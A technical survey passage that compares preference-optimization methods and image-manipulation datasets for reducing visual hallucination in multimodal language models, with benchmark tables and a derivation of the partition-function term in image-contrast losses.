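
| Training | Accuracy | F1, all questions | F1, existence | F1, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 74.7 | 64.4 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 64.8% | 78.8 | 90.3 | 35.7 |
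| DPO and image contrast, equal weights | 51.8% | 72.6 | 85.1 | 47.4 |
| AdaViP | 79.9% | 85.8 | 97.8 | 67.0 |

The manipulated images came from a careful procedure, but adding the image contrast with equal weight still lowered accuracy by 13 points, so a well-made image is evidently not enough. The equally weighted version, as Lu and colleagues describe it, has no anchor term, and a fall in the likelihood of correct responses may have contributed to the poor result.

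Using its own loss, AdaViP lowered the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.2% to 6.3%, compared with 19.9% for DPO. Its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 1.8%, but the paper doesn't report Cover, so it's unclear whether the trained model also mentioned fewer objects. The paper supports the removal procedure with example pictures but doesn't compare it numerically with crops or noise, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to the manipulated images.

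### Drawing the model's own mistakes

*OViP* bases its manipulated images on the model's own mistakes, whereas AdaViP removes objects whether or not the model tends to make mistakes about them. During training, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. The method pairs a good response with a bad one if their scores differ enough. A language model then describes a scene that fits the bad response, emphasizing how it differs from the good one, and an image generator draws the scene. For example, if the bad response mentions a toaster in a kitchen that has none, the manipulated image shows a kitchen with a toaster.

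This method targets errors the model makes, and the targets change as the model improves. But if the new image adds a toaster to the kitchen, the description "a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink" is still true, but incomplete. The method works better for substitutions, such as a cat in place of a dog, or a red refrigerator in place of a white one. The generator also draws a whole new scene, so the background and style change along with the detail.

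The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave the following results after one pass through the data. The last column is the sum of the changes in accuracy on four benchmarks of general visual ability.

| Training | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | – |
| MDPO | 3.4% | 48.6% | 25.5% | −3.05 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% | +0.88 |

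OViP left more hallucinations than MDPO did, but the model trained with OViP described more of each image and kept its general abilities. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Besides using different images from MDPO, OViP generates new responses throughout training, while MDPO used a fixed dataset.

MISP-DPO instead uses several manipulated images for each example. A loss like AdaViP's extends easily to several images by adding an exponential to the denominator for each one. If a black image, a noisy image and an edited image have implicit rewards of −4, −3 and −0.5, the edited image receives 90% of the downward push on the three, the noisy one 7% and the black one 3%. The easy images soon have little effect on training, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which manipulation is hardest.

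Even with several manipulated images, the model can still take a shortcut and reject them all by recognising damage if every one looks damaged. At least one therefore has to look like an ordinary photograph.

### Editing a single detail

Deng and colleagues come closest to the ideal of changing only one detail. They developed their editing procedure for IC-VCO, but other methods can use the same data. The procedure begins with about 21,400 examples, each with an image, a prompt, a correct response and a rejected one.

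1. A multimodal model, QwenVL-Plus, plans one edit. If the rejected response contains a specific false detail, the edit makes that detail true. Otherwise the edit contradicts a detail in the correct response.
2. The same model rewrites the correct response to fit the planned image, changing only the words it has to. The procedure records which tokens changed.
3. An image-editing model carries out the plan. It works on square pictures, so the procedure pads the original instead of stretching it, then removes the padding afterwards. This keeps the unedited areas aligned with the original.
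4. QwenVL-Plus checks the result. It corrects small mismatches in the text and discards failed edits and pictures with unintended changes.

Suppose the kitchen has a white refrigerator and the rejected response calls it red. The edit makes the refrigerator red, and the new response changes only "white" to "red". The original response is false for the edited image, and the refrigerator is the only part of the image that shows the error.

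This produced 19,453 examples, a success rate of 91%. Of these, 10,632 change an attribute, 7,993 change an object's existence and only 828 change a relation. Most (15,738) make a detail from the rejected response true. As with OViP, adding an invented object to a picture doesn't falsify a description that leaves it out, so some of the existence edits may be weaker than they look. But adding the object does reverse the correct answer to a question such as "Is there a toaster?"

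The edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 to their originals, compared with 72.9 for synthetic images from the SymMPO dataset. In PEA-DPO, Feng and colleagues instead select the mask with the lowest similarity, since they fix the mask's size and look for the largest change in meaning. This is compatible with the approach of Deng and colleagues, who fix the change in meaning and preserve as much of the rest of the image as they can.

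To test whether the edits help, Deng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with each of six methods, once on the synthetic data and once on the edited data. Besides DPO, MDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO, they used V-DPO, which adds image-based guidance to DPO, and S-VCO, Wu and colleagues' method for symmetrical image pairs. They scored the models with the same five-benchmark average they used to test the anchors.

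| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | Edited | Gain | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | Edited | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 0.08 | 64.97 | 66.08 | 1.11 |
| MDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 0.38 | 65.70 | 66.24 | 0.54 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 0.23 | 65.08 | 66.31 | 1.23 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 0.60 | 66.00 | 66.34 | 0.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 0.61 | 65.88 | 66.13 | 0.25 |
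| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 0.52 | 66.26 | 66.82 | 0.56 |

The edited data did better in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance, although most of the gains are around half a point. But the edited set has new responses as well as different images. These responses differ from the originals in only a few words, and all six methods used the record of changed tokens to focus part of the training on those words. When Deng and colleagues removed this focus from IC-VCO, its score on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave fell from 63.35 to 63.10, a loss of about half its gain from the edited data.

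The DPO results are another reason for caution. DPO never compares one response under two images, so a harder manipulated image can't help it in the way the shortcut objection predicts. It uses the edited images only as additional training images, each with a correct and an incorrect response. If local edits helped mainly by improving the image contrast, MDPO should have gained more than DPO on both models. It did on one, but on LLaVA-OneVision DPO gained 1.11 points, twice as much as MDPO.

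Every method improved scores on AMBER's existence questions for both models, by 0.4 to 6.4 points, with the largest gain from DPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. The correct answer to all of these questions is "no", so part of the improvement could come from the models answering "no" more often. On CRPE's multiple-choice existence questions, where answering "no" more often doesn't help, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +2.7 points. Scores on AMBER's relation questions fell for all six methods on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, perhaps because so few of the edits concern relations.

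Each edit took about 14 seconds on one data-centre GPU, or roughly 76 hours for the full set, not counting planning, rewriting and checking. Deng and colleagues compared the edited images only with synthetic ones. Noise did best in the IRIS comparison and takes almost no computation to add, though Deng and colleagues regard noise and crops as too easy to distinguish from the originals. To find out whether the edits are worth the extra computation, researchers would have to train on noisy, cropped and edited versions of the same pictures, using the same responses and the same image-contrast loss.

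## Giving the second image its own correct response

Careful editing weakens the cues that reveal a manipulated image, such as damage or a synthetic style. Another remedy is to give the second image its own correct response, so that each image matches one response and not the other. The cues may remain, but rejecting one kind of image no longer helps the model meet the training objective.

### Swapping the roles of a dog and a cat

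Suppose $m$ is a photograph of a dog on a sofa and $m'$ is a synthetic picture of a cat on the same sofa. The response $y$ is "A dog is lying on the sofa", and $y'$ is "A cat is lying on the sofa". Unlike the rejected responses in ordinary DPO data, $y'$ is correct for the second image.

The image-contrast loss in MDPO would use only the dog response, and would train the model to give it a higher implicit reward with the photograph than with the synthetic picture. A model could do this by recognising synthetic pictures and lowering the reward of every response to them by 0.7. The loss would then fall from 0.69 to 0.40 even if the model couldn't tell a dog from a cat.

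The reverse comparison requires the cat response to have a higher reward given the cat picture than given the dog photograph. Lowering every response to synthetic pictures now makes this second comparison worse:

| What the model learns | Reward difference, dog response | Reward difference, cat response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| To lower every response to synthetic pictures | +0.7 | −0.7 | 1.51 |
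| To match each animal to its response | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.81 |

If the habit changes both rewards by an amount $a$, the total is $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-a)$, which is lowest at $a=0$. The same is true of blur or any other cue that affects both responses equally.

Swapping the roles doesn't stop a model from using cues that link the text to the picture's style. If the responses for synthetic images often describe odd scenes, for example, the model could learn to match odd descriptions with synthetic pictures. The two responses should therefore be equally natural and differ only in the relevant detail.

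### The four terms of S-VCO

Wu and colleagues built Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization (S-VCO) on this idea. They also add a third condition, in which the model receives the prompt without any image. Writing $\varnothing$ for the missing image, the two terms for the dog response are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m,y) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y)-\hat r(\varnothing,x,y)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m',y) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\varnothing,x,y)-\hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

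The "attend" term favors a higher reward for the dog response with the dog photograph than with no image. The "reject" term favors a higher reward with no image than with the cat picture. The full loss adds the mirror images of both terms for the cat response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m,y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m',y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m',y')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m,y')$$

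At the start of training, the attend term lowers the probability of the dog response in the no-image condition, and the reject term raises it equally strongly. These effects cancel, so the first update for the dog response is the same as with the ordinary image-contrast loss.

The no-image condition starts to matter once the rewards move apart. Suppose the dog response has a reward 0.7 higher with the dog photograph than with the cat picture. If the no-image reward lies halfway between them, the attend and reject terms add up to 1.07. If the rewards with the dog photograph and the cat picture are instead 0.5 and 1.2 below the no-image reward, the terms add up to 1.24. S-VCO therefore discourages a model from making the correct response less likely with the right image than with none, relative to the reference model. But it has no anchor term, so the response can still lose probability in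 all three conditions at once.

Using both responses partly closes another gap in the image-contrast loss, which never compares a correct response with a false one. The reward differences between images can be rearranged into differences between responses:

$$\big[\hat r(m,x,y)-\hat r(m',x,y)\big]+\big[\hat r(m',x,y')-\hat r(m,x,y')\big]$$
$$=\big[\hat r(m,x,y)-\hat r(m,x,y')\big]+\big[\hat r(m',x,y')-\hat r(m',x,y)\big]$$

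If the left side grows, the sum of the two response comparisons must grow too, though one of them can still favor the wrong response. Suppose the dog response has a reward of 1.0 with the dog photograph and 0.5 with the cat picture, while the cat response has a reward of −0.5 with the dog photograph and 0 with the cat picture. Each response has a higher reward with its own image. Yet for the cat picture, training has raised the likelihood of the dog response (reward 0.5) more than that of the cat response (reward 0).

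Comparing the responses directly under each image, as Liu and colleagues do in SymMPO, would prevent this. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) keep S-VCO's four terms and add a response comparison under the original image and an ordinary image contrast. They train in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and make the current model the new reference model before each stage, which resets all implicit rewards to zero.

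### The MVC dataset

S-VCO needs pairs of images that differ in a detail the responses mention. Wu and colleagues took such pairs from two existing collections, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref, which together hold about 128,000. Their dataset, MVC (Minimal Visual Contrasts), contains 11,149 pairs with four types of contrast:

- In object replacement, one object takes the place of another, such as a cat for a dog.
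- In attribute replacement, an object changes its colour, shape or size.
- In count modification, the number of objects changes.
- In position flipping, two objects trade places, for example left and right.

Objects and attributes account for 7,189 pairs, counts for 919 and positions for 3,041. In all but the position pairs, an image generator or editor usually produced one of the two images, so a style cue is available in roughly three quarters of the dataset.

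Many pairs in the source collections are poor because the generator failed to make the intended change. To remove them, Wu and colleagues kept a pair only if the similarity between its two images was below 0.5 according to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and above 0.7 according to SigLIP, a CLIP-style encoder trained on images with text. The first threshold removes pairs with too little visible difference. The second keeps pairs with similar overall content, which models that rely on CLIP-style encoders tend to confuse. They did not apply this filter to left-right flips, which they sampled at random.

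The original texts were short captions, so GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair and then rephrased both captions as answers. One question is about the hair and clothes of a woman sweeping a floor. Both answers describe the same white skirt, shirt and apron, but her hair is blonde in one and black in the other. Because the wording is so similar, the model has few textual cues for matching a response to an image's style.

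### S-VCO's results and ablations

Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on MVC. S-VCO lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 57% to 46% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 46% to 35% for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. Their ratings on the benchmark rose from 2.16 to 2.75 and from 2.74 to 3.28, respectively. Averaged over nine scores from eight benchmarks, the relative improvement was 12.17% for LLaVA-1.5 and 8.59% for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. Training on MVC with DPO or MDPO also improved on the original models, but by less.

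The gains were generally larger on benchmarks where the base model depends more on the image. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score fell slightly on ScienceQA, where removing the images lowers the base model's score by only about 4%. This pattern fits the claim that S-VCO improves how models use images. It is weaker evidence about object hallucination, because the experiments didn't include CHAIR, Object HalBench or AMBER.

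Three ablations on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave test the symmetry, the preparation of the data and the contrast itself. CV-Bench, in the fifth column, tests visual perception.

| Training | Average gain | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | CV-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.74 | 46% | 67.6 | 41.0 |
| S-VCO on MVC | 8.59% | 3.28 | 35% | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| One-sided version on MVC | 5.98% | 3.16 | 39% | 70.1 | 42.6 |
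| S-VCO on unprocessed pairs | 6.83% | 3.10 | 35% | 71.3 | 40.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on MVC | −1.96% | 2.68 | 46% | 66.6 | 38.9 |

The fine-tuned model was trained on both images of every pair with their correct responses, but without any comparison. It ended up worse than the untrained model, so S-VCO's gain doesn't come simply from imitating the answers in MVC. The result is more convincing because Wu and colleagues report the best of about 22 checkpoints for each method, chosen by average gain, so even the best fine-tuned checkpoint did worse than the untrained model. One possible reason for the decline is that MVC's answers are short, and fine-tuning teaches a model to copy their style. An image comparison uses the same response on both sides, so the response's style contributes little.

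The one-sided version keeps the attend and reject terms for $y$ and drops those for $y'$. It still achieved about 70% of the full gain without swapping the roles. More than half of the remaining difference comes from MMHal-Bench, where the gap in hallucination rate amounts to about four questions. Over the other seven scores, the average gain is about 5.0% for the symmetric version and 3.5% for the one-sided version.

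Dropping the mirror terms also removes half of the comparisons and every correct response to a second image, so S-VCO may do better partly because it gets more training signal from each pair. A fairer test would keep the one-sided loss but choose at random, for each pair, which image is treated as the original. Rejecting synthetic pictures would then not help, and the amount of training would stay the same.

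The unprocessed pairs gave a lower average gain than MVC, but filtering and rewriting improved four of the nine scores, left two unchanged and made three worse. Most of the advantage comes from MM-Vet and the MMHal-Bench rating, while the hallucination rate was 35% either way. The ablation removed both steps together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

In an independent comparison of six methods, Deng and colleagues found that S-VCO trailed MDPO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and barely led it on LLaVA-OneVision. They gave MDPO both images of each pair as separate examples, each with its own correct response, which removed one of S-VCO's advantages. S-VCO's lack of an anchor may also have hurt it. After S-VCO training on synthetic pairs, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored about two points lower than the untrained model on AMBER's attribute questions and CRPE's existence questions. With MDPO, which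 has an anchor, its scores on both stayed close to the untrained model's.

### Pairs of real photographs

In *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, Kim and Yoon (2026) search about 17 million existing images for similar pairs instead of using image generators. Their dataset, VTC-5k (Visual-Textual Contrast), contains 5,025 pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. GPT-4o assigned each pair to one of nine types of contrast, including colour, orientation and viewpoint, then wrote a prompt and a matching response for each image. In one pair, a monarch butterfly on orange flowers faces right in one image and left in the other.

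Neither image in such a pair looks generated or damaged. But two separate photographs usually differ in more than the detail the responses mention, so the pairs are less minimal than well-made edits. The CLIP threshold also selects pairs that the model's own encoder may barely distinguish. Training only the language model could do little about that, and Kim and Yoon also adapted the image encoder during a first round of supervised fine-tuning.

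Their method, JoMPO, compares the two responses under each image and ranks three conditions for each response: the matching image, no image and the contradictory image. With $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the implicit rewards in that order, the ranking loss is

$$-\log\left(\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the matching image ranks first, and the second is the probability that the no-image case ranks above the contradictory image. The order is the same as in S-VCO, but the pushes differ. At the start of training, the ranking gives the response an upward push of 2/3 with the matching image and 1/6 with no image, and a downward push of 5/6 with the contradictory image. It therefore pushes the wrong match down harder than it pushes the right match up. The response comparisons add a push of 1/2 in each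 direction, up for the right match and down for the wrong one.

Kim and Yoon trained LLaVA-1.5 on VTC-5k with DPO, with DPO plus an image contrast against crops, and with JoMPO:

| Model and training | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | AMBER responses with a false object | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 55.7% | 34.7% | 51.6% | 61% |
| 7B, DPO | 28.3% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 52% |
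| 7B, DPO and crops | 26.0% | 23.0% | 57.6% | 50% |
| 7B, JoMPO | 12.3% | 20.8% | 58.9% | 43% |
| 13B, none | 51.0% | 31.8% | 51.9% | 52% |
| 13B, DPO | 36.0% | 27.8% | 58.4% | 47% |
| 13B, DPO and crops | 30.3% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 48% |
| 13B, JoMPO | 13.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% | 39% |

JoMPO more than halved DPO's hallucination rate on Object HalBench without reducing coverage on AMBER, so the models weren't just mentioning fewer objects. Its lead over the crop-based method was much smaller on AMBER and disappeared for the larger model.

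The symmetry seems to account for little of this. Removing it raised the share of the smaller model's AMBER responses with a false object from 20.8% to 21.3%, or about five responses, and the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 43% to 49%, or about six questions. Dropping the ranking had a larger effect on AMBER, raising the share to 24.0%.

In another test, Kim and Yoon replaced crops with the VTC images, but used them only as rejected images, the way manipulated images are ordinarily used. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 50.0% with either kind of image, and the ratings were almost the same (2.44 and 2.42). A well-chosen second photograph therefore brought almost no benefit over a crop as a rejected image. The gains appeared only with the full method, which also uses the photograph's own response.

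On the newer Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, JoMPO cut the share of AMBER responses with a false object from 54.5% to 23.5%, but coverage fell from 72.1% to 62.0%. Some of that improvement must come from shorter or more cautious descriptions.

### Responses to images that induce hallucination

Kim and Yoon look for two ordinary photographs, whereas *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) creates second images that lead a particular model into a mistake. A detector finds an object that belongs to the scene, such as the sink in a kitchen, and the procedure masks it, repeating both steps until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing sink, the image counts as hallucination-inducing.

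The training data come from the model's own descriptions of these images. The two responses in each pair begin with the same text, then one continues with an accurate sentence and the other with a sentence that mentions an absent object. HII-DPO applies ordinary DPO to these two sentences with the masked image as input. The second image thus has its own correct response, as in S-VCO, but the loss never compares two images.

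Yang and colleagues also used about 800 such images to build a test that measures how often a model mentions the masked object. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also trains on pairs of single sentences.

| Training | Response-level rate, Object HalBench | AMBER responses with a false object | Masked object mentioned | VQAv2 accuracy |
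|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 78.4% |
| HII-DPO, random objects masked | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 78.0% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 77.8% |
| SENTINEL and image contrast | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 77.0% |

HII-DPO beats SENTINEL by only 1.5 and 1.1 points on the two standard benchmarks, and both differences are within sampling error. Most of the reduction may therefore come from the sentence-level pairs. When Yang and colleagues used whole responses instead, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.0% to 12.5%. Choosing masks that induce hallucination had its clearest effect on the masked-object test, which uses the same masking procedure as the training data.

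HII-DPO also has a one-sidedness of its own. Yang and colleagues split the log-odds that a model claims an object is present into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid m',x)}{P(\text{no claim}\mid m',x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(m'\mid\text{claim},x)}{P(m'\mid\text{no claim},x)}}_{\text{visual evidence}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid x)}{P(\text{no claim}\mid x)}}_{\text{language prior}}$$

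Training can change either part. Since the preferred sentence always leaves out the missing object, a model could lower the loss by mentioning sinks less often in every kitchen. Adding pairs that use the unmasked photographs and prefer a sentence mentioning the sink would remove this shortcut, as the cat response does for the dog photograph. AMBER's Cover score would show whether the model had taken the shortcut, but Yang and colleagues don't report it.

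The last row of the table challenges the idea of giving the second image its own response. Yang and colleagues added the masked images to SENTINEL's training data as ordinary manipulated images, which the loss always rejects. The resulting model hallucinated less than HII-DPO on every measure in the table, but its accuracy was 1.4 points lower on VQAv2 and 1.3 points lower on ScienceQA than with SENTINEL alone.

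Yang and colleagues attribute these losses to the image contrast, which also penalises the parts of a description that are still true of the masked image. They say this makes the model write shorter descriptions and makes it less likely to describe details. Some of the drop in hallucination could therefore come from the model describing less, and we cannot tell how much without coverage scores.

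## Whether rewards can be compared across different images

SymMPO and IC-VCO both give the second image its own correct response, partly for a theoretical reason. Both papers argue that the image-contrast loss doesn't follow from DPO, because it compares two images but omits their partition functions $Z$, which differ between images and so don't cancel.

The omission is common. In the MDPO paper, Wang and colleagues include the partition function $Z$ in their summary of DPO but don't discuss it when they introduce the image contrast. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise drops $Z$ from the text-only loss and then varies the image without restoring it.

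### The missing term

The argument of Liu and colleagues, who developed SymMPO, has four steps:

1. The reward behind DPO has two parts, $r(m,x,y) = \hat r(m,x,y) + \beta \log Z(m,x)$.
2. $Z(m,x)$ generally differs between images, because it sums over every response the reference model could give to a particular image.
3. The Bradley-Terry probability that the original image beats the manipulated one is therefore $\sigma(u+c)$, where $u$ is the difference in implicit rewards and
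$$c = \beta \log Z(m,x) - \beta \log Z(m',x).$$
4. The image-contrast loss uses $\sigma(u)$, which amounts to setting $c = 0$ for every pair.

A small example shows what $c$ can represent. Suppose the kitchen photograph has only two possible descriptions, the correct one and the one with the toaster, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. Annotators dislike blur, so blurring the photograph lowers their reward for either description by 2. With $\beta = 1$, the numbers are:

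| Image | Description | Reward $r$ | Best model's probability | Implicit reward $\hat r$ | $\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 3 | 88% | 0.57 | 2.43 |
| Original | Toaster | 1 | 12% | −1.43 | 2.43 |
| Blurred | Correct | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Blurred | Toaster | −1 | 12% | −1.43 | 0.43 |

For the correct description, annotators would choose the original image over the blurred one 88% of the time, since $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The best model answers identically for both images, so $u = 0$ and the whole gap is $c = 2$. A loss that includes $c$ would fit the annotators' choices without changing the model, but a loss without $c$ could fit them only by making $u = 2$, which would teach the model to treat the images differently for no good reason.

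### What the omission does to the gradient

Liu and colleagues treat $c$ as a constant during training. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the gradients with and without the missing term are

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{image}} = -\sigma\big(-(u+c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta u, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

Both push the model in the same direction for any given pair, and only the strength differs. For a pair with $u = 0.7$:

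| $c$ | Weight with $c$ included | Weight with $c$ left out |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Leaving out $c$ makes the push more than five times as strong as it should be when $c$ is 2, and less than half as strong when $c$ is −2. If $c$ were the same for every pair, a developer could partly compensate by changing the learning rate. Variation between pairs is harder to correct because it changes which pairs influence training most.

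Liu and colleagues interpret $c$ as a difference in the overall quality of responses to the two images. They suggest that ignoring it makes a model attend too much to uninformative images and reason too little about complex ones. Deng and colleagues, who developed IC-VCO, describe it as an uncontrolled offset that shifts the decision boundary for each example. Neither team measured $c$, so its typical size is unknown.

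The weight never reaches zero with or without $c$, so the missing term affects how strongly training updates the model on each pair, but it doesn't set a point at which those updates should stop.

### A reward for which Z equals one

Rafailov and colleagues proved a result about DPO that weakens the objection. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the input, which for an image and a prompt means

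$$r_2(m,x,y) = r_1(m,x,y) + f(m,x)$$

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences between responses to one input, and they lead to the same best model. DPO can therefore use any member of an equivalent set, and it uses the implicit reward $\hat r$. For that reward, the partition function is

$$Z(m,x) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid m,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(m,x,v)}{\beta}\right) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid m,x) = 1$$

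where $v$ ranges over all responses. Because $Z$ equals one for every image, $c$ is zero. If the reward is the log ratio itself, the image-contrast loss is a proper Bradley-Terry loss with nothing missing.

But the equivalence holds only when comparing responses to the same input, where $f(m,x)$ cancels. Across two images, the difference $f(m,x) - f(m',x)$ remains. In the kitchen example, the annotators' rewards predict an 88% preference for the original photograph, while the implicit rewards predict 50%. Choosing $\hat r$ therefore doesn't affect DPO, but using it in the image-contrast loss assumes that $f(m,x) = f(m',x)$.

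The assumption is that "the original is the better match" refers to how strongly an image favors the response over other possible responses, not to the quality of the image itself. This meaning suits a loss intended to improve visual grounding, since a model's answers shouldn't depend on whether people prefer sharp photographs. It also agrees with the MDPO paper, which requires the original image to be more compatible with the prompt and response. Developers assign the labels when they make the manipulated image, rather than asking annotators to score image-response pairs, so there is no human reward whose true $c$ the training fails to recover.

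The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so the loss also assumes that the reference model underestimates how much better the response suits the original image than the other image.

Liu and colleagues are right that the loss doesn't follow from DPO for an arbitrary reward, but it does follow from the Bradley-Terry model plus this assumption about the labels. The assumption fails for the blurred kitchen because the best model should describe both images the same way. The problem is with the manipulated image, and a developer can see it without calculating $Z$.

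### Whether Z changes during training

Liu and colleagues say that $Z$ does not depend on the parameters being trained, while Deng and colleagues call it policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with the model. They disagree because they understand the reward differently.

If annotators or another outside source fix the reward, $Z$ depends only on that reward and the reference model, so it stays constant during training. But the equation $r = \hat r + \beta\log Z$ then holds for the best model and generally not for a model partway through training.

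Alternatively, the equation could define the reward of the current model. Substituting it into the definition of $Z$ gives

$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid m,x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(m,x,v) + \beta \log Z(m,x)}{\beta}\right) = Z(m,x)\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid m,x) = Z(m,x)$$

This is true for any positive $Z$, so it does not determine $Z$, which could change with the model, stay constant or equal one. The missing term has a definite value only when something outside the model fixes the reward, and nothing does so in the image-contrast loss.

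### Bounding, learning or replacing the term

Luo and colleagues keep both partition functions in their derivation of Image-DPO and then remove them with an inequality. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\sigma(u+c) \;\le\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(2u) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(2c)$$

If $Z$ is fixed, the last term doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the other term, an image-contrast loss with $2\beta$ in place of $\beta$, minimises an upper bound on the full loss. The bound is valid but weak. For $u = 0.7$ and $c = -2$, the full loss is 1.54 and the bound is 2.12. At this $u$, the bound's gradient weight is 0.20 whatever the value of $c$, so the bound doesn't restore the differences between pairs that concern Liu and colleagues. The published derivation drops the term in $c$ but keeps the inequality sign. Without that term, the right-hand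 side isn't always an upper bound. In this example it would be 0.22, which is below the full loss of 1.54.

Another option is to learn the missing quantity, as Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, do for text. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains on single responses with a score, such as a thumbs up from a user. With no second response, nothing cancels $Z$, so a separate function $V(x)$ estimates $\beta\log Z(x)$. The loss is

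$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \hat r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Richemond and colleagues show that an inaccurate $V$ can distort the trained model, although a constant works if the true value is the same for every input. They criticise KTO, an earlier method for scored responses, for assuming a constant $Z$ across the prompts in a batch. In their tests on text models of up to 3 billion parameters, DRO outperformed KTO. The two methods also differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much the estimate of $Z$ contributed.

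Adding a learned $V$ to the image-contrast loss would probably allow the loss to fall without any change in the model's answers. The loss would become $-\log\sigma\big(u + V(m,x) - V(m',x)\big)$. In DRO, the observed scores constrain $V$, but here the only data are labels that always mark the original image as preferred. $V$ could take high values for undamaged photographs and low values for crops, which would drive the loss towards zero while $u$ stayed at zero. Setting $Z$ to one prevents this, because the loss can then fall only if the response's probabilities change.

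Other work on text compares responses across inputs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts responses to different prompts, and Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, ask annotators which of two responses better answers its own instruction. People can do this fairly consistently. Pairs of annotators agreed on 62% of comparisons between summaries of different posts, compared with 69% for summaries of the same post. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 68.8% and 70.1%.

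The loss that Bansal and colleagues use, Joint Preference Optimization, compares the joint probability of instruction and response. It therefore contains a correction for how likely the model finds each instruction:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} = \hat r(x,y) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

When the instructions are identical, the correction cancels and the loss reduces to DPO. The corrected loss beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points in win rate on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue. The correction shows that developers can choose how rewards should compare across inputs, although it isn't the missing $Z$. An exact counterpart for images would need the probability of the image, which models like LLaVA don't provide because they predict only text.

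### SymMPO's response pairs

SymMPO avoids the problem by comparing responses under each image separately. Let $y$ be the correct response to $m$, and $y'$ the correct response to $m'$. The paired loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y) - \hat r(m,x,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m',x,y') - \hat r(m',x,y)\big)$$

Each comparison involves a single image, so the partition function cancels, as in DPO. For example, the model learns to favor the dog response when given the dog picture and the cat response when given the cat picture.

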